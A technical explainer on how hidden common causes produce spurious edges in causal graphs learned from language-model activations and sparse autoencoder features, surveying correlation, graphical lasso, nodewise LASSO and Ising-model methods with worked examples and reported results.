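# Detecting hidden confounders in learned causal graphs of neural network components

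## What is a hidden confounder in a network whose activations can all be read?

A neural network such as a language model computes its output through many internal parts, each of which takes a numerical value, its activation, every time the network runs. Mechanistic interpretability studies how those parts together produce the network's behaviour. Researchers in this field build causal graphs, which are diagrams with a node for each part and an edge wherever one part affects another. They can work out the edges one at a time for a handful of parts, but when there are thousands they learn the graph from data, often from activations recorded while the network runs normally on a set of prompts (observational data).

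In statistics, a confounder is a variable that causally affects two or more others and so makes them vary together. A confounder that nobody has recorded is called a hidden confounder, or hidden common cause. It may cause a learned graph to contain a spurious link, which is an edge between two parts that have no direct link. A direct link is a causal effect of one part on another that passes through no other recorded part.

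Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer carries a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of neurons, transforms the information at each position separately. Here, "component" means a neuron, an attention head or the whole output of a layer, any of which can serve as one variable in a causal graph.

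A component can also be a learned feature. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give as one likely reason that a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions out of a large dictionary. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, an activation vector $x$ goes through an encoder and a decoder:

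$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one SAE feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero.

### Two features and a third

In an invented example, feature C, in an early layer, measures how strongly a text reads as French. Feature A, in a middle layer, tracks grammatical gender, and feature B, in a late layer, tracks prices in euros. Suppose $A = C + \varepsilon_A$ and $B = C + \varepsilon_B$, where C and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. A and B then have a correlation of one half, although neither affects the other. A researcher who has recorded only A and B sees this correlation and draws an edge between them.

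A researcher who has also recorded C can adjust for it. The partial correlation of two variables is the correlation left between them after linear adjustment for all other recorded variables. With one variable to adjust for, it is

$$\rho_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AC}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}}$$

Here $\rho_{AC}$ and $\rho_{BC}$ are both $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the numerator is zero and the edge disappears. The more general idea is conditional independence, which means that among prompts with the same value of C, knowing A doesn't help predict B. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero partial correlation and conditional independence are equivalent. SAE features are far from Gaussian (they are zero most of the time and never negative), so for them either condition can hold without the other.

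Controlling for a noisy measurement of C removes only part of the spurious correlation. If the available variable is C plus noise of variance 1, the same formula gives a partial correlation of one third, down from one half. This case is common in networks, where a recorded feature often captures only part of the common cause.

### Observing and intervening

Unlike adjustment, intervention does not require a record of the common cause. An intervention sets a component's activation from outside and lets the rest of the network run. In the example, raising A by one unit leaves B unchanged, while raising C by one unit raises both A and B. The observational data alone would suggest that raising A by one unit raises B by half a unit, because a regression of B on A has a slope of one half.

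Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) build their argument on this difference in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three levels. Associational claims are about whether A correlates with B, and recorded activations are enough to test them. Interventional claims are about whether changing A changes B, and testing them requires controlled modification. Counterfactual claims, at the top level, are about what would have happened on one particular prompt under a change that nobody made. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at the next. They point out that a correlation is equally consistent with A causing B and with a confounder causing both, and that only interventional evidence can distinguish the two.

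Their worked example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Suppose the activations at some layer predict refusal accurately. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but the layer may not cause it, because earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. That concept would be a hidden common cause in the sense used here.

Interpretability researchers may often conflate the levels. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They call this a potential gap, which is appropriate because they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the same criticism of claims about latent reasoning models, which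 carry out intermediate steps of reasoning in their activations instead of in text. Claims about that reasoning often rest on what an observer can read out of the activations, without a test of whether the structure found there drives performance. A later section covers what interventions can and cannot settle.

### Readable is not the same as recorded

In medicine or economics, a cause is hidden when nobody can measure it. A language model seems to be the opposite case, because anyone who has the weights can read every number in its forward pass, the computation from prompt to output. That computation is a known sequence of arithmetic operations, and running it twice on the same prompt produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. This raises the question of what could be hidden.

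The answer lies in the word "recorded". A learned graph covers a chosen set of variables: some features, at some layers, at some token positions. For each recorded component $X_i$ one can write

$$X_i = g_i(\text{recorded causes of } X_i,\; U_i)$$

where $U_i$ stands for everything else in the forward pass on which $X_i$ depends. Many textbook methods for learning causal graphs assume that the terms $U_i$ are independent of one another, and this is precisely the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. In a laboratory science the assumption has some appeal, since each $U_i$ may be a separate source of noise. A deterministic network has no separate sources of noise. All variation in the data comes from variation in the prompts, so every $U_i$ is a function of the same prompt. Two such terms could be independent, but nothing in the set-up makes them so.

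Recording every variable would eliminate hidden confounders, but the graph would then be the network's own wiring diagram, with an enormous number of connections. No statistical method could estimate its edges, because the variables determine one another exactly. Researchers learn graphs to get something smaller, and any smaller graph leaves variables out. *Position* (2026), a separate paper on unstated assumptions in mechanistic interpretability, names the usual assumptions about what is left out. "Feature completeness" means that the SAE captures all causally relevant features, and "circuit completeness" means that the chosen components account for all causal pathways. If either assumption held, a hidden common cause would be unlikely.

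### What a learned graph leaves out

The prompt is the most basic variable missing from the graph. The researcher has the text, but the graph has no node for properties such as "written in French" or "quotes a court ruling", and any such property can activate dozens of features at once. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic activations, includes correlated firing because concepts that co-occur in data tend to fire together inside networks. It also includes hierarchies in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Adjusting for the exact prompt doesn't solve the problem, because each activation then has a single value, which leaves no variation to correlate.

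A hidden confounder can also be in a layer or token position that the graph does not record. The refusal example of Joshi and colleagues involves an unrecorded layer. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) illustrates an unrecorded position with an image model, where patches of the picture serve as tokens. A feature labelled "Despair" fires most strongly on a patch of background floor, but tracing the activation back to the input leads to a different region, which shows spilled pills. A graph that recorded only the floor patch would miss that cause, and any second feature at that patch that also drew on the pills would seem to be linked to the first.

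Attention patterns can also be hidden confounders. An attention pattern is the set of weights with which a head copies information between positions, and everything the head moves scales with those weights. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which trace a model's computation on a single prompt, hold the patterns fixed to make the effects between features linear. In their graph for a prompt that asks for the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out. Because attention patterns vary across prompts, they become one more unrecorded variable with many effects when a graph is learned from many prompts instead of one.

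SAEs add an omission of their own, since they do not reproduce the activation exactly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the SAE error as the activation minus its reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$. The network itself runs on $x$, so later components respond to $e$ as well as to the recorded features. Suppose that two later components respond to the directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the activation vector. Their inputs are

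$$w_k^\top x = w_k^\top \hat{x} + w_k^\top e, \qquad k = 1, 2$$

Fixing every recorded feature also fixes $\hat{x}$. The remaining covariance between the two inputs is $w_1^\top \Sigma_e w_2$, where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance of the error given the features. Unless this is zero, the two components stay dependent after adjustment for every feature in the dictionary, so a graph-learning method may connect them.

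Engels and colleagues found a good deal of structure in the SAE error, so the leak may matter. If the error were weak and equally spread across all directions, $w_1^\top \Sigma_e w_2$ would be small, and it would be zero for components that respond to perpendicular directions. They fitted linear maps from the activation to the SAE error, using about 247,000 token activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps predicted about half of the error vector's variance (between 15% and 72%, depending on the SAE), which suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn whole subspaces. Larger SAEs also did badly mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a wider dictionary shrinks this hidden variable without much changing where it acts.

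### How much do SAEs miss?

The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained: the mean squared reconstruction error, divided by the error of a guess that always equals the average activation. By this measure recent SAEs look nearly complete. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show why the impression misleads. In many models a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first in the text. These "massive activations" can put almost all of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE that reproduces this direction well gets an excellent score whatever it does with the rest. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the total splits as

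$$\text{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{rest}$$

and since the PC1 term is close to zero, the score understates the error elsewhere by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. The table gives their results for SAEs with 64 active features per token, at the middle layer of nine models.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
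| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The last column is more relevant for a graph of features, because most of what distinguishes one text from another lies outside PC1. These SAEs are fairly small, with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Wider SAEs leave less unexplained, but the gain seems modest. In a separate GPT-2 run, doubling the dictionary lowered the figure from 14.9% to 13.1%.

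Other recent figures are similar. The SAEs in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) leave 10–20% of the variance unexplained, with one exception. Two further SAEs in that paper, of the Matryoshka type (which trains features in nested groups), leave about 4% unexplained for Gemma-2-2B and 6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also reports that SAEs explained about the same fraction of variance in a trained Pythia-70M as in an untrained copy, so variance explained is evidently a weak guide to whether the features capture what the network has learned to compute.

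Later layers use the part of the activations that the SAE leaves out. When Delisle and Tan replaced the activations with their SAE reconstructions while the model ran, the prediction loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token across the nine models. Without the replacement, the losses were 2.5 to 4.5 nats. Ameisen and colleagues give the error its own node in their attribution graphs, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graphs include its effects but not its causes. According to the forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors*, such nodes carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts. A graph learned from feature activations alone has no error node. McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem to measure how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

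### One quantity in many pieces, and one divisor for all

PC1 causes a further difficulty because an SAE can split it across many features. An activation's position along PC1 is one continuous number that a single feature could represent, but Delisle and Tan found it spread over 38 to 106 features per dictionary, which they call tiles. Each tile points partly along PC1, and the parts that point elsewhere can cancel. In a graph, the tiles would form a dense cluster of edges that all result from that one number. Adjusting for a few tiles would not remove the cluster, because each tile measures the number imperfectly, like the noisy copy of C in the invented example.

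The split is also arbitrary, because SAEs that differ only in their random seed divide PC1 differently. The affected features are the ones that look most important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much damage removing them does, and in five of the models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run. A graph over those features would have different nodes if the SAE were retrained. The Gemma 2 models, whose variance is less concentrated, did not show this pattern among their top features.

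The last omission is a divisor. Transformers rescale the residual stream before most of their operations. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all $d$ coordinates:

$$r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}$$

If one coordinate grows, $r$ grows, and all the others shrink after the division. Take two positive quantities $u$ and $v$ that are independent of each other and of $r$. After the division they are no longer uncorrelated:

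$$\text{Cov}\!\left(\frac{u}{r}, \frac{v}{r}\right) = E[u]\,E[v]\,\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{r}\right) > 0$$

The quantity $r$ is then a common cause of everything computed from the rescaled vector, and massive activations can make it vary widely. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these divisors along with the attention patterns. Some SAEs add a second division of the same kind before encoding. Delisle and Tan note that OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's activation separately. Gemma Scope 2 instead divides all activations by one fixed number during training, which cannot make two features vary together because it is constant.

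### What the architecture already rules out

Knowing the network's layout does help, because it excludes many links before anyone looks at data. Consider two SAE features $i$ and $j$ that come from the same activation vector $x$, at the same layer and the same token. Their activations are

$$f_i = \sigma(w_i^\top x + b_i), \qquad f_j = \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

Both equations depend only on $x$ and constants, so neither contains the other feature. Within one forward pass, $f_i$ can only affect computations downstream of $x$, and none of these feed back into $x$. Features $i$ and $j$ therefore cannot cause each other, and an edge between them in a learned graph is spurious if it claims a causal effect. The same is true of two neurons in one MLP layer at one token, or two attention heads in one layer, because each pair computes in parallel from a shared input.

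The argument holds only under three conditions. First, "same layer" must mean the same place of measurement. McDougall and colleagues train SAEs at three places in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP), and an attention feature can affect an MLP feature with the same layer number. Second, each feature must be computed at a single layer. Crosscoders, a relative of the SAE, can compute one feature from several layers at once, and such a feature has no definite place in the order of computation. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 avoid this by tying each feature's encoder to one layer. Third, the argument applies only within one forward pass, because when a model generates text, a feature can influence the next token, which feeds into everything computed afterwards.

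Features from the same vector are still often strongly dependent. By elimination, this dependence comes either from causes they share in earlier layers, and ultimately in the prompt, or from how the features were extracted.

Extraction can create dependence in at least three ways, one of which is overlap between encoder directions. Before $\sigma$ is applied, the covariance of the two features is $w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $x$. Even if $x$ were noise with equal variance in all directions, this would be proportional to $w_i^\top w_j$. A GPT-2 activation has 768 dimensions, and Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for it have 3,072 features. That many directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so some pairs must correlate for purely geometric reasons.

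A feature can also drop to zero because of competition from other features. A TopK SAE, as Engels and colleagues define it, keeps the $k$ largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore lose its place in the top $k$ to an unrelated feature that is slightly larger, even when the evidence for its own concept has not changed.

The third way is absorption, which can reverse the sign of a dependence. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied SAE features that seem to detect the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires there and also carries the "starts with S" information. The SAE then needs one fewer active feature, and its training rewards using fewer.

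The effect also appears in a toy model with known features. A parent feature fired on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%, and the child fired only when the parent did. In the resulting SAE, the parent's feature fired only when the child was absent. These rates imply a correlation of about +0.40 between the true features and about −0.11 between the SAE's versions of them. A graph learned from the SAE would show the child suppressing the parent, a relation that is not in the underlying data.

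The architecture excludes less across layers and positions. A component can affect only what comes later in the computation, and in a language model that reads from left to right, it can affect only its own position and later ones. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs so that a feature's causes all lie in earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions. This order fixes the direction of any edge between two components but doesn't establish that the edge exists, since a common cause is also possible. The residual stream makes common causes likely, because what one layer writes into it stays available to all later layers. A feature in layer 10 and a feature in layer 20 may correlate because the first feeds the second, or because both respond to something that layer 3 wrote.

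### Why a spurious link matters

Most uses of a causal graph of components involve changing one component to affect another. In the invented example, someone who wants to reduce B and trusts the learned edge will suppress A. Based on the regression slope, they will expect B to fall by half a unit for every unit taken from A. B doesn't change, and suppressing A disturbs whatever else depended on it. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift behaviour a particular way, fails in the same way if the direction was chosen because it correlates with the true cause.

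An experiment by Delisle and Tan gives some idea of the practical harm. They ranked features by how much damage removing them did, picked five from the top 50, and tried to use these to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" to match a different subject. The edits never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they first removed the features aligned with PC1 from the ranking, the success rates rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 64% either way. The parallel is loose because a ranking is not a learned graph, but the problem has the same source, a dominant shared quantity that made the wrong components look important.

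A monitor can use A to predict B even if A does not cause B, as long as C drives both. It stops working when the prompts change so that B arises in some other way, or when someone trains or edits the network to suppress A. Joshi and colleagues collect failures consistent with this, including probes that break down when the data shift and model edits that revert when the prompt is paraphrased. They do not trace each failure to a hidden common cause, and some surely have other explanations. The difference between prediction and causation still matters for a safety monitor, because A and B may stop occurring together on the unusual prompts it was installed to catch.

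## How is a graph of interactions learned from activations?

The methods in this section use only observational data, in a table with one row per token and one column per component (usually an SAE feature). Each method turns that table into a graph. The simplest methods look at two columns at a time, and the others adjust for the remaining columns as well. None of them can adjust for a variable that has no column, so they all assume that the table contains every relevant variable. (Later sections cover graphs built from gradients, interventions or attention patterns.)

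SAE features probably violate this assumption. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE with fewer features than the network mixes parts of correlated features. They consider it almost certain that language model SAEs are too narrow in this sense and that the underlying features are correlated. If so, a missing feature also contaminates the columns that are present.

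### Counts and correlations

The simplest score is the number of tokens on which two features both fire. If feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of $N$ tokens and feature $j$ on a fraction $p_j$, independent firing would produce about $N p_i p_j$ coincidences. Two features that each fire on one token in a thousand would coincide about once in a million tokens. A feature that fires nearly everywhere coincides with everything, so raw counts are hard to interpret. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing the observed rate of joint firing, $p_{ij}$, with the rate expected by chance:

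$$\text{PMI}_{ij} = \log \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

Pearson correlation does something similar for activation strengths.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used co-occurrence to find clusters of SAE features in language models. In one cluster, features for "some of" and "all of" fire together, in proportions that vary as the text ranges from "many of" to "almost all of". They conclude that we can't assume SAE features are independent, especially in small SAEs. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) correlates features in neighbouring layers, because this takes little enough compute to cover all features and does not depend on a particular prompt. Many features had a near-copy in the next layer, probably because the residual stream carries the same direction forward.

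An edge in such a graph means only that two components vary together. It has no direction within a layer, but any causal link between layers must run from the earlier layer to the later one. Correlation also connects components when one affects the other only through a third. For example, if A affects B and B affects D in a linear chain, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step, A and D have a correlation of 0.64, so the graph has three edges although there are only two direct links.

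### Conditional activation probability

Dividing the number of times two features fire together by the number of times one of them fires makes the score asymmetric. Here $A_i = 1$ means that feature $i$ fires. If $P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$ is close to one, then $p$ fires nearly every time $c$ does, and $c$ may be a special case of $p$, as "tennis racket" is of "tennis". The graph then gets an arrow from the parent $p$ to the child $c$.

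The direction of this arrow comes from frequency alone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)}{P(A_c = 1 \mid A_p = 1)} = \frac{p_p}{p_c}$$

so the higher of the two probabilities always belongs to the arrow from the more common feature to the rarer one. The arrow means "more general than" and has no causal meaning. The score doesn't correct for chance either. A feature that fires on 95% of inputs will look like a parent of almost every other feature, even if it is independent of them all.

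Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested graphs of this kind on image encodings. They trained six types of SAE on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and on the image activations of Gemma 4. One type has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, they computed conditional activation probabilities on 500,000 images, discarded very dense nodes and very small fragments, and deleted any edge that a longer path already implied. They then used another 500,000 images to check for properties expected of a hierarchy. The checks on meaning tested whether children were more specific than their parents and whether siblings resembled one another. The checks on activations included whether a parent fired when its child did and whether their strengths rose and fell together.

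For an ordinary TopK SAE trained on CLIP, the graph contained about 2,100 features, roughly a third of the dictionary, and 3,000 edges. It did well on the checks of meaning but badly on several of the activation checks. Even when parent and child both fired, the parent tended to fire more weakly when the child fired more strongly, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Most graphs had few features below their second level. In the built-in hierarchy, parents and children fired consistently by design, but the children were generally no more specific than their parents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives absorption from conditions that any optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy, so better training of the same kind of SAE may not remove it.

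An edge can have an unexpected source. In a graph for CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a general "pool" feature with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables among its descendants. These have little in common visually, but CLIP learns from images paired with text, and the word "pool" connects them. They also report groups of features with no apparent relation beyond spurious co-activation.

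### The precision matrix and the lasso

To remove the indirect edge between A and D in the chain above, a method has to adjust for B. The precision matrix $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, does this for all pairs at once. The partial correlation of $i$ and $j$ given every other recorded variable is

$$\rho_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = -\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}$$

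so a zero in $\Omega$ means no edge. In the earlier example, where C drives both A and B, the two matrices (in the order A, B, C) are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

A and B have a covariance of 1 but a zero in the precision matrix.

For Gaussian data, an edge means that two variables stay dependent when all the other recorded variables are held fixed. The edge has no direction, because $\Omega$ is symmetric. It also needn't represent a direct link, even when no variable is missing from the table. Suppose A and B are independent with variance 1, and both feed a later component $D = A + B + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1. Among tokens with the same value of D, a high A tends to go with a low B, and the partial correlation of A and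 B is −0.5. A graph that spans several layers can therefore contain edges between components whose only connection is a shared effect.

With real data, the researcher has only a sample covariance matrix $S$. *Dependence Modeling in Ultra High Dimensions with Vine Copulas and the Graphical Lasso* (2017) points out that its inverse will in general have no zeros, so every pair would get an edge. The graphical lasso adds a penalty that sets small entries to exactly zero:

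$$\hat\Omega = \arg\max_{\Omega \succ 0}\; \log\det\Omega - \text{tr}(S\Omega) - \lambda\sum_{i\neq j}|\Omega_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants. The condition $\Omega \succ 0$ restricts the search to valid (positive definite) precision matrices. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser graph, while a smaller one keeps more of the dependence structure but makes the estimate more variable (*Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data*, 2026).

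An SAE with 131,000 features has about 8.6 billion pairs of features, too many to solve for directly. One shortcut is to ignore all covariances smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value. If this splits the features into separate groups, the graphical lasso would have split them the same way, so each group can be solved on its own.

The other shortcut is nodewise LASSO, which the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*. It replaces the single large problem with one regression per variable. Each column is predicted from all the others, with a penalty on the coefficients:

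$$\hat\beta^{(i)} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{2n}\Big\|x_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\beta_j x_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|\beta_j|$$

Here $x_i$ is the column of values for variable $i$, and $n$ is the number of rows. Without a penalty and with unlimited data, the coefficient of $j$ would be $-\Omega_{ij}/\Omega_{ii}$, which is zero exactly when the precision matrix entry $\Omega_{ij}$ is zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, under certain conditions, the method recovers the correct graph as the data grow if the variables are Gaussian and the graph is sparse. Each pair of variables appears in two regressions, and its coefficient may be zero in one but not the other, so a researcher has to decide whether one nonzero coefficient is enough for an edge. *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) used regressions of this form on image classifiers to find categories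 whose output score is nearly a linear combination of a few other categories' scores.

Even these regressions take a lot of computation when each has 131,000 predictors, so researchers first screen out unlikely neighbours. *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2014) uses screening alone, estimating a variable's neighbours by thresholding its correlations. This misses pairs that have a strong partial correlation but no ordinary correlation. Losing the edge between A and B in the example with D is harmless, but screening also discards a real link when another path of opposite sign cancels its effect.

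### A feature graph for Gemma 2 27B

In a preliminary experiment, a researcher applied nodewise LASSO to an SAE for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, with about 131,000 features. The data were random sequences of web text, with 200 activation samples per feature. An average of 134 features fired on each token. For every feature, the researcher tested its correlations with the others, corrected for the number of tests, and kept only the strongest candidates. LASSO regressions then selected each feature's neighbours from these candidates, and an edge between two features counted only if the regressions for both features found it.

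The researcher ran the whole procedure 30 times on fresh samples. Each run had a control in which every feature's values were shuffled separately, which destroys any dependence between features. The estimated share of false edges is the number of edges found in the controls divided by the number found in the real data.

| Found in at least this many runs | Edges in real data | Edges expected from controls | Estimated false share |
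|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

At the chosen threshold of 10% false edges, an edge is kept if it appears in at least two of the 30 runs. This leaves 57,047 edges, fewer than one for every two features. Only 302 appeared in all 30 runs. Near-duplicate features may explain part of the drop, because LASSO tends to keep one of several interchangeable predictors and may keep a different one on each sample.

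The researcher inspected only these 302 edges, which connect 227 features. The largest cluster had 98 features, and many of the smallest were apparently duplicates with nearly the same direction. The clusters between these sizes were the most coherent and mostly grammatical: nine features for possessive pronouns, nine for forms of "to be" with some description, seven for "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb, and five for "has been". The largest cluster was less coherent, and some of its parts mixed technical jargon, legal language and code, although one grouped uses of the digit 2 as a prefix. Edge strength was only weakly related to the similarity of the features' directions, so the graph contains information beyond the SAE's weights.

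The researcher acknowledges substantial limitations. SAE activations aren't Gaussian, so the result is not a true precision graph, and the pre-screening makes it a thinned-out correlation graph. Each run had only one shuffled control, and several settings still need tuning. Stability across samples of the same dataset also doesn't show that the features or edges reflect what the network does. This last limitation applies directly to hidden confounders, because an edge produced by an unrecorded topic would survive resampling just as well as one produced by a direct link. The shuffled control only protects against coincidence, since shuffling removes dependence from every source, including common causes.

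A 2026 workshop paper, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, reports similar results with a related method. It covers SAEs for Gemma models on web text and on biology text from a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. The graphs were sparse and stable under resampling, and neither the similarity of feature directions nor raw correlation explained them well. Some of their structure appeared in both datasets and some in only one, so the paper treats each graph as conditional on its dataset.

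### The Ising model on binarised features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, reject the Gaussian model altogether, both because SAE activations are sparse and non-negative and because a TopK SAE fixes how many can be active at once. A method that assumes Gaussian data would therefore give inconsistent estimates of which features are conditionally independent. They keep only whether each feature fires, setting $s_i = +1$ if it does and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't, and fit an Ising model, which originated in the physics of magnetism:

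$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how much features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together (positive) or exclude each other (negative), given the states of all the other features. The model is pairwise, since it has no term for three features at once.

An exact fit would require a sum over every possible pattern of firing, and 512 features have $2^{512}$ patterns. Bhalla and colleagues use pseudo-likelihood instead, which needs only the probability of each feature given the rest. In the Ising model this is a logistic regression:

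$$\log\frac{P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j$$

The method chooses the $J$ and $h$ that make all these regressions fit best together. It resembles a binary version of nodewise LASSO, except that it forces $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$ during the fit. An information criterion that penalises extra edges sets the regularisation strength. If $i$ and $j$ share an edge, switching $j$ on multiplies the odds of $i$ firing by $e^{4J_{ij}}$, with every other recorded feature held fixed. Like an entry of the precision matrix, the edge has no direction.

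A zero coupling is equivalent to conditional independence only if the pairwise model is correct and every firing pattern has nonzero probability. A TopK SAE violates the second condition because patterns with more than $k$ active features never occur. Competition for the $k$ places also creates negative dependence between features, which pairwise terms can only approximate.

Bhalla and colleagues wanted the couplings in order to find groups of features that jointly represent one continuous concept. Such concepts often lie along a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold. For example, the days of the week form a circle. SAEs tend to cover a manifold with many features that each respond to a part of it. If the parts barely overlap, the features exclude one another and their couplings are negative. If all the features are active everywhere on the manifold, the couplings are positive.

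Their synthetic test used 48 known manifolds, with six variants each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was a 128-dimensional sum of points on four of these manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and grouped the features by applying a community-detection algorithm to the absolute values of their couplings. The groups matched the true manifolds most cleanly when about 8 to 16 features were active per data point. Unrelated manifolds shared features when fewer were active, and single manifolds broke into fragments when more were.

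Bhalla and colleagues introduce the Ising model to separate features that represent the same manifold from features whose concepts merely occur together in text. In the synthetic data, they drew the four manifolds at random each time, so no two concepts tended to occur together. The test therefore shows that the couplings can recover groups, but it doesn't show that they can reject this kind of co-occurrence, which is the hard part.

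On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared five measures of similarity: the angle between feature directions, conditional activation probability, Pearson correlation, pointwise mutual information and Ising couplings. They used nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, and judged the results by eye from heat maps. Ising couplings and conditional activation probability separated the three concepts best, while direction and Pearson correlation did not separate them. With so few features and no numerical scores, the evidence is weak, and it gives little reason to prefer Ising couplings to the much simpler conditional probability.

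They then applied the Ising method without labels to an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 19. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already identified with labelled data. It also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. But they describe this kind of recovery as unreliable, because many features respond to several concepts, which blurs the couplings.

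These successes are a reason for caution in reading the graph as causal. The features that cover the temperature manifold all come from the same activation vector, so they can't affect one another. They are coupled because they all depend on the temperature that the text describes, which has no node in the graph. Bhalla and colleagues describe the couplings as direct interactions with indirect correlations factored out, but the method factors out only correlations that run through other recorded features.

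### Choosing whole sets of parents

The methods described so far score pairs. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) score complete sets of parents, because some features may need several at once. Their Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE) looks for parents that are broader than the child, so an arrow from parent to child again means that the parent is more general.

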